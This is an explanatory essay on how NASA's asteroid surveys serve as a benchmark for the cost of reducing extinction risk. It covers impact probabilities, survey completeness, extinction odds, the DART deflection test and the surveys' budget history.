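# Asteroid detection as a yardstick for the cost of reducing existential risk

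## Why asteroid surveys became a benchmark for existential risk

Asteroid surveys use telescopes to search for asteroids and comets on orbits close to Earth's and calculate whether any will hit Earth. A large enough impact could kill most people, and possibly everyone. The United States has done most of the searching since the 1990s, with numerical targets, so the spending, targets and results are all on record. Few other efforts to prevent a possible cause of human extinction have such a record, so economists, philosophers and charitable funders use the surveys as a benchmark. They work out what it cost to remove a small amount of extinction risk and compare other efforts with that, including work on AI safety.

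### Near-Earth objects and the sizes that matter

The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* defines a near-Earth object (NEO) as an asteroid or comet that comes within 1.3 astronomical units of the Sun at its closest point. One unit is the average distance from Earth to the Sun. Asteroids are lumps of rock, mostly from the belt between Mars and Jupiter, while comets are a mix of rock and ice. The surveys focus mainly on the roughly one-fifth of NEOs whose orbits pass within 0.05 units of Earth.

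Size matters so much because the energy of an impact grows with the mass of the object, and mass grows with the cube of its diameter. An asteroid ten times as wide hits with roughly a thousand times the energy. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a study that the US Congress requested, has approximate figures for the three sizes that recur in this subject:

| Diameter | Energy, in megatons of TNT | Scale of damage | Survey goal |
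|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 300 | Regional | Find 90% by 2020 |
| 1 km | 100,000 | Possible global catastrophe | Find 90% by 2008 |
| 10 km | 100 million | Mass extinction | None of its own; the 1 km goal covers it |

An object about 10 km across made the Chicxulub Crater in Mexico some 65 million years ago and very likely killed off the dinosaurs. Most calculations of human extinction risk from asteroids start at this size, though it is much less clear that such an impact would kill all humans. In the fatality model that the National Research Council used, an impact by an object larger than 10 km kills everyone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, writes in *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* that such an impact would "probably" cause human extinction. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) assumes only that the chance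 is at least 1%, because people live in very varied ecosystems and have technology that might help some of them survive. Using 1% instead of certainty makes the estimated cost of reducing extinction risk a hundred times higher.

The 1 km line marks the size at which an asteroid impact might harm the whole planet. An impact that put enough dust into the stratosphere would cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the crater. NASA's advisers in 1992 put the threshold between 1 and 2 km, while later modelling suggested 2 or 3 km. The National Research Council doubted that a sharp threshold exists, because the effects probably depend on the location, the type of surface and the season. So 1 km is a cautious choice, and humanity would probably survive an impact just above it, though the impact would be a catastrophe.

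An object 140 m across threatens a region, so finding objects of this size does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The exception is when the same telescopes find one of the few large objects not yet discovered.

Astronomers estimate these diameters from an asteroid's brightness by assuming how much light a typical surface reflects. When newer studies raised the average share reflected from 11% to 14%, the typical estimated diameter shrank by at least 10%, according to the National Research Council.

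An asteroid survey changes only what people know about the danger. Leaving small disturbances aside, whether a given asteroid will hit Earth in the next century is already determined. The National Research Council compares surveying to looking both ways before crossing a street. Once astronomers know an object's orbit, they can, in nearly every case, stop worrying about it. The statistical danger from the objects they have not yet found and tracked is the *residual risk*. The share of the estimated population that they have found and tracked is the survey's *completeness*. If a survey finds an asteroid on course for Earth, the knowledge saves lives only if someone can deflect it or prepare for the impact.

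### How the survey goals came about

In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact, and the worldwide dust cloud it raised, had ended the age of the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the hazard the next year, but only a few small teams were still searching for asteroids. After an asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics raised the hazard with Congress, and in 1990 the House of Representatives told NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects.

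The detection study appeared in January 1992 as NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*. At the discovery rate of the time, a near-complete search would have taken more than a century, even for the larger objects. The workshop behind the study proposed six new telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would find more than 90% of the threatening objects more than 1 km across within two decades. It expected the programme to cut the risk from impacts by up to 75% over 25 years. It already described the cost as a form of insurance, calling it "a modest investment to insure our planet against the ultimate catastrophe".

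Fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark scars that observers on Earth could see for months. The following year, a working group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker shortened the survey timetable to ten years. Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, traces the ten-year goal to Shoemaker's group and describes NASA as having recently adopted it. Most later accounts, including Bolden's in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, say instead that Congress set the goal in 1998. *Asteroids* (1998), NASA's summary of a House hearing that May, reports that the agency's Carl Pilcher committed to the target and said NASA had doubled the search budget, while the subcommittee's chairman complained that the budget was still too small. Some legislators wanted to spend more than the agency did, which matters when people read the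 budget as a sign of how much the public cares.

NASA upgraded existing telescopes instead of building the dedicated one that Shoemaker's group had asked for. The search, by then known as the Spaceguard Survey, came close to its target by 2009 and passed it soon afterwards. Bolden later said it was an estimated 95% complete.

By then Congress had set NASA a harder task, passing a law in December 2005 that required it to find 90% of NEOs at least 140 m across within 15 years. The administration budgeted no new money for the search and Congress approved none, so little happened in the first five years. In 2022 Congress wrote into the U.S. Code that NASA had missed the goal. The astronomer Amy Mainzer blamed a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*, an account of a House hearing. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope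 that should reach 90% within 10 to 12 years. Congress's stated reasons don't fit the target well. Its 2008 findings open with the extinction of the dinosaurs, yet a 140 m asteroid has less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy of the one that struck Chicxulub.

### The terms and the formula

*Extinction risk* is the probability that humanity dies out in a stated period. The number means little without the period, because 1 in 1 million per century is about the same risk as 1 in 100 million per year.

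*Existential risk* is wider than extinction risk. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom (2013) includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Extinction must be premature to count because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down. If the chance of extinction this century were 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a permanent collapse with survivors were 2 in 1,000, existential risk would be 3 in 1,000. Asteroid calculations usually count only extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with estimates that also count permanent collapse.

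A *basis point* is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. A risk that falls from 0.50% to 0.49% has fallen by one basis point.

The *expected lives saved* by a measure are the number of lives it would save if the catastrophe were coming, multiplied by the probability that it is. Preventing a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1 billion people saves 100,000 expected lives, even though the measure will almost certainly save nobody.

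The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the total amount a population will pay for small reductions in the risk of death that together are expected to save one life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million. The current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

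Two lines of arithmetic then connect a survey to a price:

Risk reduction = probability of impact × probability of extinction given impact × share averted

Cost per basis point = cost × 0.0001 ÷ risk reduction

The probability of impact should cover only the objects that the survey would find, over the period in which the warning is useful. The *share averted* is the fraction of the expected harm that advance detection would prevent, through deflection or preparation. The formula is similar to the one in Newberry, where cost per life equals cost divided by the product of the probability of impact, the number of lives an impact would take and the chance that detection averts the loss. Replacing the number of lives with the probability of extinction gives a cost per unit of extinction risk instead of a cost per life.

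In an example with invented round numbers, a survey costs $100 million. The chance that an extinction-size asteroid hits this century is 1 in 1 million, the chance that such an impact kills everyone is 10%, and early warning would avert half of the harm. The survey therefore reduces the risk by 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million. The cost per basis point of risk reduction is $100 million × 0.0001 ÷ 0.00000005, or $200 billion.

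With 8 billion people alive, the same risk reduction saves 400 expected lives, not counting future generations or deaths in catastrophes that leave survivors. That works out to $250,000 per life, far below the value of a statistical life that American transport planners use. It is equivalent to $200 billion per basis point of extinction risk, which sounds much more expensive, because a one-basis-point reduction saves 800,000 expected lives among people alive today.

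The $200 billion figure is a rate per basis point of risk reduction. Nobody could spend that much this way, because the whole extinction risk from asteroids in the example is 1 in 10 million, or a thousandth of a basis point. The rate also changes in proportion to every input. Lowering the chance of extinction given impact from 10% to 1%, with everything else fixed, raises the cost to $2 trillion per basis point.

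### Who uses the benchmark, and for what

Some writers use the asteroid case mainly to demonstrate a method. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level impacts "by way of example", in an article about extinction risks in general. Newberry, writing for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, updated that estimate and offered asteroid detection as a counterexample to the view, held by many people, that nothing done today could have a predictable effect on the very distant future. A wrong input does limited damage when the aim is to demonstrate a method, because a reader can replace it and redo the calculation.

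AI Impacts wanted to know what it costs to lower the probability of extinction by 0.01%, or one basis point, and picked planetary defence as one of two cases because information was available. That is a sensible reason to study a case, but using the case as a standard is risky because the risks with good data may also be unusually cheap or unusually expensive to reduce. The cost estimate is also only as reliable as its weakest input, which is the chance that an impact kills everyone.

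A third group reads asteroid budgets as evidence of what societies will pay. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whose 2004 book *Catastrophe* features in Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, proposed that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability, and used the rule to suggest that the current effort was inadequate. The rule fits only a programme that removes the entire risk; a survey that would avert half of the harm justifies at most half of the sum. More recently, the Darden School of Business' *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection* describes a model by Asa Palley and colleagues that calculates how highly a government must value a life for a new telescope to be worth buying. The National Research Council held that how much to invest "requires a political, not a scientific, answer". Budgets do record such answers, but if a legislature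 funds surveys with the extinction of the dinosaurs in mind and writes a 140 m target into the statute, it is unclear which risk it means to pay to reduce.

The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became interested in asteroids while looking for causes to support. Its *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) gave several reasons. An impact could conceivably threaten human survival, and engineers had designed ways to deflect an asteroid. Unlike other global risks such as nuclear war, this one was also "extremely quantifiable" because scientists had estimated how many near-Earth asteroids there are at each size and could track how many they had found.

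That reason applies to the probability of impact and the completeness of the search, but not to the consequences of an impact. The same review considered those harder to assess because only one impact in recorded history had done serious damage. The review was brief, a "shallow investigation" in the funder's words, and it listed the reliability of the damage estimates among its open questions.

NASA reported that it had found every near-Earth asteroid of 10 km or more, and as of September 2011 it had found 911 of an estimated 981 over 1 km, or 93%. The best available estimate of the remaining risk was 91 deaths a year, averaged over the very long run. Open Philanthropy concluded that reducing this risk substantially would take a new telescope. Most benchmark figures report the average cost of the whole programme, which is therefore a poor guide to the marginal cost of reducing the risk further.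 Donors in 2013 could only fund the search for the last 70 or so large asteroids and the far more numerous small ones.

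## How much impact risk there is and how much a survey removes

How much risk a survey removes depends on three numbers: the probability of an impact, the probability that an impact causes extinction, and the share of the risk that the survey averts. Astronomers have measured the first fairly well, to within a factor of about five even for the largest asteroids. Writers have had to choose values for the other two, and their choices together change the estimate of risk removed a thousandfold.

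### How often asteroids hit Earth

Craters are the oldest evidence of impacts, but few survive on Earth. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) report in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* that geologists recognise about 200, most of them less than 650 million years old, because erosion, sediment, lava and plate movement have destroyed or buried the older ones. The Moon has kept far more. To estimate the impact rate, researchers count the craters on a patch of lunar ground, divide by its area and age, and work out the size of the asteroid that made each one. A 1 km asteroid leaves a lunar crater about 20 km wide. Few craters that large lie on young ground, so researchers have to estimate the rate of big impacts from ground so old that a different population of objects may have struck it.

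Counting the asteroids themselves avoids that problem. The impact rate is then the number of near-Earth objects of a given size times the average chance that each one hits Earth in a given year. The National Research Council estimated the number of objects over 1 km at about 940 and the average chance at 1.6 in a billion, which works out to one impact every 665,000 years.

Telescopes miss dark, small and distant objects more often than bright, large and near ones, so estimating the total number requires a population model that corrects for the missed objects. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) started from simulations of asteroids drifting out of eleven source regions in the main belt, with comets as a twelfth source, and recorded the orbits they ended up on. For each kind of orbit and each brightness, they used the calculated chance that the Catalina Sky Survey,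 a telescope search in Arizona, would have detected the object. They then fitted the mix of sources so that the simulated detections matched the real ones, which covered more than 15,000 objects between 2013 and 2022. This gave the number of objects at each brightness, which they converted to size using infrared measurements of 428 objects from the space telescope WISE, because dark asteroids show up about as well as pale ones in infrared. They estimated that there are 830 ± 60 objects over 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 over 140 m.

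The National Research Council's intervals, which it described as very approximate, stand up well against the newer work except at the largest size:

| Diameter, at least | Average interval, National Research Council (2010) | Average interval, newer models | Chance per century, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 30,000 years | 19,000–24,000 years | 1 in 190 to 1 in 240 |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 570,000–660,000 years | 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 6,600 |
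| 5 km | 30 million years | 31–63 million years | 1 in 310,000 to 1 in 630,000 |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 250–500 million years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million |

The newer figures for 140 m and 1 km come from *NEOMOD 3*, and those for 5 km and 10 km from the 2021 study. The match at 1 km is reassuring because the two estimates used different surveys and corrections. *NEOMOD 3* also implies a rate of lunar cratering that falls between two standard rates derived from crater counts. It does less well with objects 10 m across, for which it implies a hit every 40 years, while observations of fireballs in the atmosphere imply one every 10. That gap has no bearing on extinction, but it shows that a model's error bars cover only the errors its makers considered.

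The 10 km row matters most here and has the least evidence behind it. The 2021 study simulated three copies of each of 42,721 main-belt asteroids wider than 5 km for a billion years and recorded every collision with a planet. The copies differed in how fast the heat they radiate pushes them inward or outward. This method is more direct than multiplying averages. But astronomers know of only two near-Earth asteroids of about 10 km or more, Eros and Ganymed, and Nesvorný and colleagues included objects down to 5 km partly because they would otherwise have had nothing to check the model against. They also left out comets.

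The Chicxulub impact isn't enough to determine which interval is right, because it would be unsurprising under either one. The chance of at least one such impact in the past 66 million years is 48% if they occur every 100 million years on average, and between 12% and 23% if they occur every 250 to 500 million years.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method for 140 m objects. They simulated the orbits of 5 million objects over 150 years with NASA's orbit calculator, and three hit Earth. Scaled to the real population, that is one impact every 11,000 years, about twice the rate in *NEOMOD 3*. With only three hits, the difference could easily be due to chance.

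The older estimates that Nugent and colleagues collected are more useful. The astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate is within about 15% of two published since 2021, although far more objects were known by then. Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered objects probably move on orbits like those of the known ones, since a large hidden population would have had to escape every survey so far. They make an exception for objects from other planetary systems, of which astronomers have seen very few.

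Newberry's calculation uses figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the average chance of an impact per century at about 1 in 5,000 for objects of 1 to 10 km (one every 500,000 years) and about 1 in 1.5 million for larger objects (one every 150 million years). His figure for 1 to 10 km objects is slightly higher than *NEOMOD 3* supports. Replacing his figure for larger objects with the 2021 rate would cut the estimated benefit of searching for them by 40% to 70%.

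### How astronomers know what they have missed

Astronomers can't directly count the asteroids missing from a catalogue, so they estimate its completeness from repeat detections. If a telescope searches the sky without regard to the catalogue and detects 200 asteroids over 1 km, 190 of which are already listed, the catalogue is about 95% complete.

The repeat-detection method assumes that catalogued and uncatalogued objects are equally easy to see, which isn't quite true. An asteroid that spends most of its time near the Sun in the sky is hard to detect even once, so it is under-represented among both new and repeat detections, and the catalogue looks more complete than it is. A population model handles this better in principle, because it calculates the chance of detection for each orbit, but it depends on having the orbits right. For objects larger than roughly half a kilometre, the two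 methods agree within their errors, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023), the version of the model before infrared data were added, and repeat detections may be more accurate there. For smaller objects, down to about 50 m, the model gives slightly lower completeness than repeat detections do.

Dividing the number found by the estimated total is a poor way to measure the completeness of a nearly finished survey. *NEOMOD 3* estimates the total number of large asteroids with an uncertainty of 7%, which is more than the 5% thought to be missing. Its central estimate of 830 is even lower than the 911 that NASA counted as found in 2011, so some of those 911 are presumably less than 1 km across. Revisions to the brightness values in the main catalogue also change the number found. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they reduced the number of known objects above the brightness that usually stands for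 1 km by 49.

*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), a study of telescope designs, reports that more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids had been catalogued as of November 2026. The catalogue includes about 95% of those at the kilometre scale, 40% of those between 140 m and 1 km, and 10% of those between 45 m and 140 m. The 40% figure is uncertain, because estimates of the share found among all those over 140 m have ranged from 38% to 55% in recent years.

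Surveys should have found a much larger share of 10 km asteroids than of 1 km asteroids, because an asteroid ten times as wide reflects about a hundred times as much light. Newberry thinks NASA is very likely right that it has found all the 10 km asteroids.

### What finding no impactor does to the risk

Completeness gives the residual probability of an impact directly:

Residual probability = original probability × (1 − completeness)

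This holds if none of the known objects is on course to hit. Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023) report in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* that none of the catalogued kilometre-size objects threatens Earth in the next 100 years. If the original probability is 1 in 5,000 per century and the survey is 95% complete, the residual probability is 1 in 100,000 per century. Ord's figure for asteroids of 1 to 10 km is 1 in 120,000, which from the same original probability implies that the survey is just under 96% complete.

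For asteroids 10 km and over, Ord's estimate of the risk falls a hundredfold, from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. The remaining risk is an allowance for the chance that the population models are wrong. If they are right, there may be no such asteroid left to find. Some allowance is reasonable because, according to the National Research Council, the last undiscovered objects are the ones on unusual orbits, where the models are least reliable.

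Orbits become harder to predict further ahead, which is why routine checks stop at about 100 years, but the catalogue stays useful for longer. Near-Earth objects eventually hit a planet, break up near the Sun or leave the solar system, and new ones from the asteroid belt replace them. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that a new object over 1 km arrives about once every 4,000 years. A finished search would therefore stay nearly complete for many centuries, provided someone kept tracking the objects. Newberry's calculation counts one century of benefit, so it leaves out the benefit in later centuries.

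The search changed only what people know, so the survey's benefit has to be worked out from the risk as estimated beforehand, not from the later fall in the estimate. Before the search, there was a 1 in 1.5 million chance that a 10 km asteroid would hit this century, and if one was coming, the survey would very probably have found it. The share of the risk averted is then the chance that the warning would have helped. Dividing the cost of the survey by the fall in estimated probability assumes that this share is 100%. With Newberry's value of 5%, the same survey looks twenty times less cost-effective.

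### Whether a 10 km impact would kill everyone

Matheny assumes for the calculation that an impact of this size would end humanity, and AI Impacts thinks extinction is probable. Newberry assumes the chance of extinction is at least 1%. None of these estimates is based on measurement.

Researchers' knowledge of large impacts comes partly from Chicxulub, which killed about 75% of species. Debris falling back through the atmosphere may have started fires around the world, and the climate may have cooled sharply for a year or more. Nugent and colleagues, drawing on work from the 1990s by Chapman and Morrison and by Toon and colleagues, write that a large impact could also produce nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and acid rain, and release heavy metals from the asteroid. Dust alone could in some cases block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis.

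Modellers can't check such results against an observed case. They rely on traces of old impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests, all either long past or far smaller. The National Research Council found that, apart from studies of the Chicxulub impact, few groups had modelled the worldwide effects of impacts by objects several kilometres across.

Even a perfect model of the dust would not be enough to estimate how many people would die in an impact winter. They would die mainly of hunger, so the death toll would depend on how long harvests failed, how much food was stored, who controlled it, and what people could catch or grow in the dark and cold. The fatality model that the National Research Council used does not include these factors. It sets deaths at 10% of the world's population for a 1.5 km object, rising to 100% at 10 km, and the council said that the shape of this curve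 was assumed.

An impact could also kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. A famine that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million alive. For extinction, every group would have to die, including those with large food stores, on remote coasts or in bunkers, or the survivors would have to dwindle afterwards. The impact-winter research supports the claim that billions could die, but it gives much less support to the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

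Newberry offers 1% only as a lower bound, which is easier to defend than a best estimate. The true figure could be higher, because modern populations depend on harvests and trade that an impact would wreck, and an earlier impact wiped out three-quarters of species. A careful person could settle on 2% or 40% without contradicting any of this evidence.

Using a 10 km cut-off also means assuming that smaller impacts never cause extinction. In the 2021 simulation, impacts by asteroids of 5 to 10 km are about seven times as common as impacts by larger ones. If each were a seventh as likely to cause extinction, the total extinction risk from asteroids would double. On Ord's figures, impacts by asteroids of 1 to 10 km are 300 times as common as impacts by larger ones, so even a very small average chance of extinction from them would matter. The surveys would have reduced that risk too, since they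 have found about 95% of those asteroids.

### What the DART test says about the share averted

Matheny assumed that detection and deflection would remove half of the risk. Newberry used 5% as a placeholder and did not try to improve on it, because the evidence is poor (nobody has ever averted an impact) and because detailed public discussion of deflection could help someone misuse it.

The best evidence so far is NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatens Earth. Dimorphos took only 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect of the crash within weeks, rather than the years needed to detect a change in its path round the Sun. The crash shortened each orbit by 33 minutes and, according to Nugent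 and colleagues, changed Dimorphos's orbital speed by 2.6 millimetres per second.

A push this small is enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed along its path round the Sun changes how long each orbit takes, so it gets further ahead of or behind its original course with every orbit. The displacement is about three times the change of speed multiplied by the time elapsed. A change of 2.6 millimetres per second puts the asteroid 2,500 km out of place after ten years and one Earth radius after 26. Nugent and colleagues therefore think a similar mission, with years to decades of notice, could plausibly prevent an impact by an object of about the same size.

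A 10 km asteroid with the same density as Dimorphos would have about 290,000 times its mass, and the same spacecraft would change its speed by about 9 billionths of a metre per second. A century later, the asteroid would be less than 100 metres from where it would have been anyway. A spacecraft a thousand times heavier would shift it by about 85 km in the same time, which is still far too little. These figures are rough because the rock thrown out by a crash adds to the push by an amount that varies between asteroids, but no plausible variation would make the shift large enough. Deflecting a 10 km asteroid would take something much more powerful. The National Research Council discussed nuclear explosions close to an asteroid or on its surface, which nobody has tried.

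The European Space Agency's follow-up mission, Hera, reached the two asteroids in November 2026 and began surveying them from 25 to 30 km away, according to ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids*. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART's crash would leave a crater or reshape Dimorphos. Hera's surprising early images showed that the crash had flattened one whole face of the asteroid into a stadium-sized crater, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. Dimorphos is also tumbling and surrounded by hundreds of boulders, according to the agency's account in YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026).

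The images both help and complicate estimates of the share averted. They confirm that the crash had a large effect on the asteroid, but they also show how hard it was to predict what kind. An asteroid that changes shape when hit might break up when hit harder, which could help or create a new danger, depending on where the pieces went. To turn the DART result into a rule for other asteroids, engineers also need the mass of Dimorphos, which images alone don't give. Even with the mass, Hera's measurements can only show how a loose body 150 m wide responds to a small spacecraft, not how one 10 km wide responds to a nuclear explosion.

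Deflecting an asteroid depends as much on warning time as on technique. The National Research Council describes a simulation in which a ten-year search for objects over 140 m gave one to several decades of warning for most of those on course to hit Earth. For much of that time, nobody would be sure that the object would hit. In December 2004 astronomers gave the asteroid Apophis, nearly 300 m across, a real chance of hitting Earth in 2029, but later observations ruled this out. A government might have to pay for a deflection mission while a collision was still much less likely than not, and a botched mission could make matters worse. However, the council thought governments would almost certainly spend enormous sums once scientists had identified a large object on a collision course. If a 10 km asteroid were found 80 years ahead, governments would have time to invent technology that no one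 has designed yet.

Besides attempting deflection, people could use a warning to store food, build shelters and move away from the point of impact. Newberry includes these measures in the share averted, but uses the same 5% for an impact that kills 1.9 billion people and for one that threatens extinction. The two should probably differ. Saving most of 8 billion people through a long failure of harvests would take far more food than any country holds, whereas preventing extinction would only require keeping some thousands of people alive in a few places until crops grew again. With decades of warning, that looks achievable even if every attempt at deflection failed. So 5% seems low as the share of *extinction* risk that an early warning would avert, and Matheny's 50% is not obviously too high. This judgement depends mostly on shelters and food, so DART hardly affects it.

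### Comets, which the surveys mostly miss

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun and are too far away for telescopes to see for nearly all of that time, so no proposed survey could catalogue them. A team convened by NASA found that these comets come close to Earth about a hundredth as often as asteroids do and account for about 1% of the total impact risk (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*). The team advised NASA to spend its limited search money on asteroids and short-period comets.

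That advice made sense when asteroids made up 99% of the impact risk. Surveys have since removed most of the risk from large asteroids but little of the risk from large comets. If comets made up 1% of the original risk at 10 km, they would pose a risk of 1 in 150 million per century, the same as Ord's figure for the asteroids that remain. The comet share could well be higher, because the 1% is an average over all sizes and comets tend to be larger than asteroids. For catastrophic impacts in general, Newberry, again following Ord, puts the comet risk at about 1 in 120,000 per century, which is 4% of the original asteroid risk.

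A better search would find more incoming comets, but too late to do much about them. Stokes and colleagues expected at least months of warning for most threatening comets, and the National Research Council expected a very few years at most. Nobody could deflect a large comet in that time with today's methods, so warning would reduce the risk almost entirely through stores and shelters, much of which people would need to have built before the comet was found. Comets therefore leave a risk of extinction that further spending on telescopes would barely lower.

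### Which inputs are measured

| Input, for objects of 10 km and over | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an asteroid impact per century, before any search | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 5 million | Measured indirectly, from asteroid counts and simulated orbits |
| Completeness | About 99% | Inferred from measured completeness at 1 km, with an allowance for model error |
| Chance of extinction given impact | At least 1%, up to near certainty | Assumed |
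| Share averted | 5% to 50% | Assumed; DART tested deflection at 150 m |
| Comet risk, compared with the original asteroid risk | 1% to 4% | Estimated for impacts in general, not for this size |

With Ord's impact probability, a 1% chance of extinction if one hits, and a share averted of 5%, the search for 10 km asteroids reduced the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 3 billion. If extinction is certain after an impact and the share averted is 50%, the reduction is about 1 in 3 million. Settling the impact rate completely would change either result by a factor of five at most. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people could survive years without harvests, and what they would do with a warning.

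## What the surveys have cost

Two totals for the cost of the asteroid surveys are in use, about $70 million and about $600 million. Both are based on NASA's spending, and each is roughly right for what it covers. The smaller total covers the search for large asteroids up to 2012. The larger one also covers the next seven or eight years, when NASA looked mainly for asteroids too small to cause extinction and paid for much of the DART deflection test. Using the larger total makes each life saved, and each basis point of risk removed, look more than eight times as expensive.

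### The network proposed in 1992

The workshop that NASA held for its 1992 study priced each of the six proposed telescopes at $8 million: $6 million for the instrument and its building, $1 million for light detectors and $1 million for computers. A central office to coordinate the observing and calculate orbits would have needed another $2 million of equipment, bringing the cost of building the network to $50 million.

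The running costs are less clear, because the workshop gave $8–10 million a year in one place and $10–15 million in another, while its separate items add up to $13–16 million. On the published figures, 25 years of searching would have cost $250–425 million at the prices of the time. The workshop expected other countries to pay more than half of this and suggested that NASA spend $47 million over the first eight years. The estimates exclude deflection, which the workshop thought would cost far more but would be worth paying for if an asteroid was heading for Earth.

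### The search for large asteroids up to 2012

Instead of building this network, NASA paid small teams to search with existing telescopes, which was far cheaper. The search received only $4 million a year from fiscal year 2002 to 2009, or $32 million in total, according to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. The National Research Council gives the same annual figure and notes that it excludes Arecibo, the giant radio telescope in Puerto Rico whose radar helped measure asteroids' orbits precisely. In 2013, after the budget had grown, Bolden told Congress that NASA was still funding only three survey teams, which used five telescopes.

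*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the surveys' total cost at $71 million by 2012 but cites no source. Newberry gives about $70 million by 2013, citing a paper by Mainzer's team and the record of a House hearing, and warns that the figure may not include every relevant cost.

Budget records support both. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier 2019), a history by the head of space policy at the Planetary Society, lists annual spending from 2008. Spending from 2008 to 2012 adds up to $41 million. Adding $4 million a year for 2002 to 2007 makes $65 million, which leaves $6 million of the total for 1998 to 2001. The true figure for those four years could be somewhat higher, but not by enough to change the total much.

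More than a quarter of the $71 million was for fiscal year 2012, when the budget jumped to $20.4 million. That year began in October 2011, just after NASA had counted 93% of the asteroids over 1 km as found. Finding those 93% therefore cost about $50 million, a small fraction of what the 1992 network would have cost. The network would also have done more, since the workshop expected it to track as many as 100,000 smaller objects and to give at least three months' warning of 35% of the threatening long-period comets over 1 km.

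### Where the $600 million comes from

Newberry cites Dreier for the $600 million but doesn't show the sum. Dreier's annual figures can be grouped like this:

| Fiscal years | Search and related research | DART | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | $41 million | – | $41 million |
| 2013–2015 | $101 million | – | $101 million |
| 2016–2019 | $182 million | $162 million | $343 million |
| 2020, as proposed | $88 million | $72 million | $160 million |

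Adding spending after 2012 to the earlier $71 million gives a total of $515 million by 2019, or $675 million with the proposed 2020 budget. Newberry's $600 million falls between these totals and seems to be a round figure for spending up to about 2020.

This total has two faults when used in a calculation about extinction. It includes DART, although Newberry sets out to measure the benefit of detection alone. Without DART, the total is about $350 million by 2019, or $440 million with 2020. A very small part of that was also spent on studying deflection. AFP's *NASA asteroid defense program falls short* (2014) reports that only $1 million of the $40 million annual budget went to planning how to deflect asteroids or evacuate people.

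The other fault matters more. By 2012 NASA had found nearly all the large asteroids, and most of the later money went towards the 140 m goal. NASA's auditors counted 862 known asteroids of about 1 km or more in July 2014. The count was 873 by March 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's policy briefing *Leading on Global Planetary Defense Efforts*. The increase of 11 understates the number found, because revised brightness values took other asteroids off the list, but the large asteroids still can't account for much of the spending.

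The larger total still has some merit. The later surveys tested the population models and kept known orbits up to date, and an analyst who wants to show that detection is good value is safer overstating its cost. MacAskill seems to have moved toward the larger total, since his 2022 piece in Big Think puts the cost at "a few hundreds of millions of dollars".

NASA raised the budget partly for reasons other than protecting people. Dreier links the two big increases, proposed for 2011 and 2014, to plans for sending astronauts to an asteroid, which required finding a suitable one. Dreier also thinks Congress gave DART early funding partly because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new mission. Part of this spending could fairly be counted as a cost of human spaceflight, but the budget doesn't show how much.

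DART comes to about $314 million, including the amounts that NASA then projected for 2020 to 2023. Neither published total includes European spending on the European Space Agency's Hera mission.

### What the 140 m goal was supposed to cost

Congress took the 140 m target from NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). The team simulated many combinations of ground and space telescopes, allowing for weather, moonlight and other obstacles. Several combinations could find 90% of the objects within 7 to 20 years of starting in 2008, and would cost $236–397 million to build and run. The team thought money was a greater obstacle than technology.

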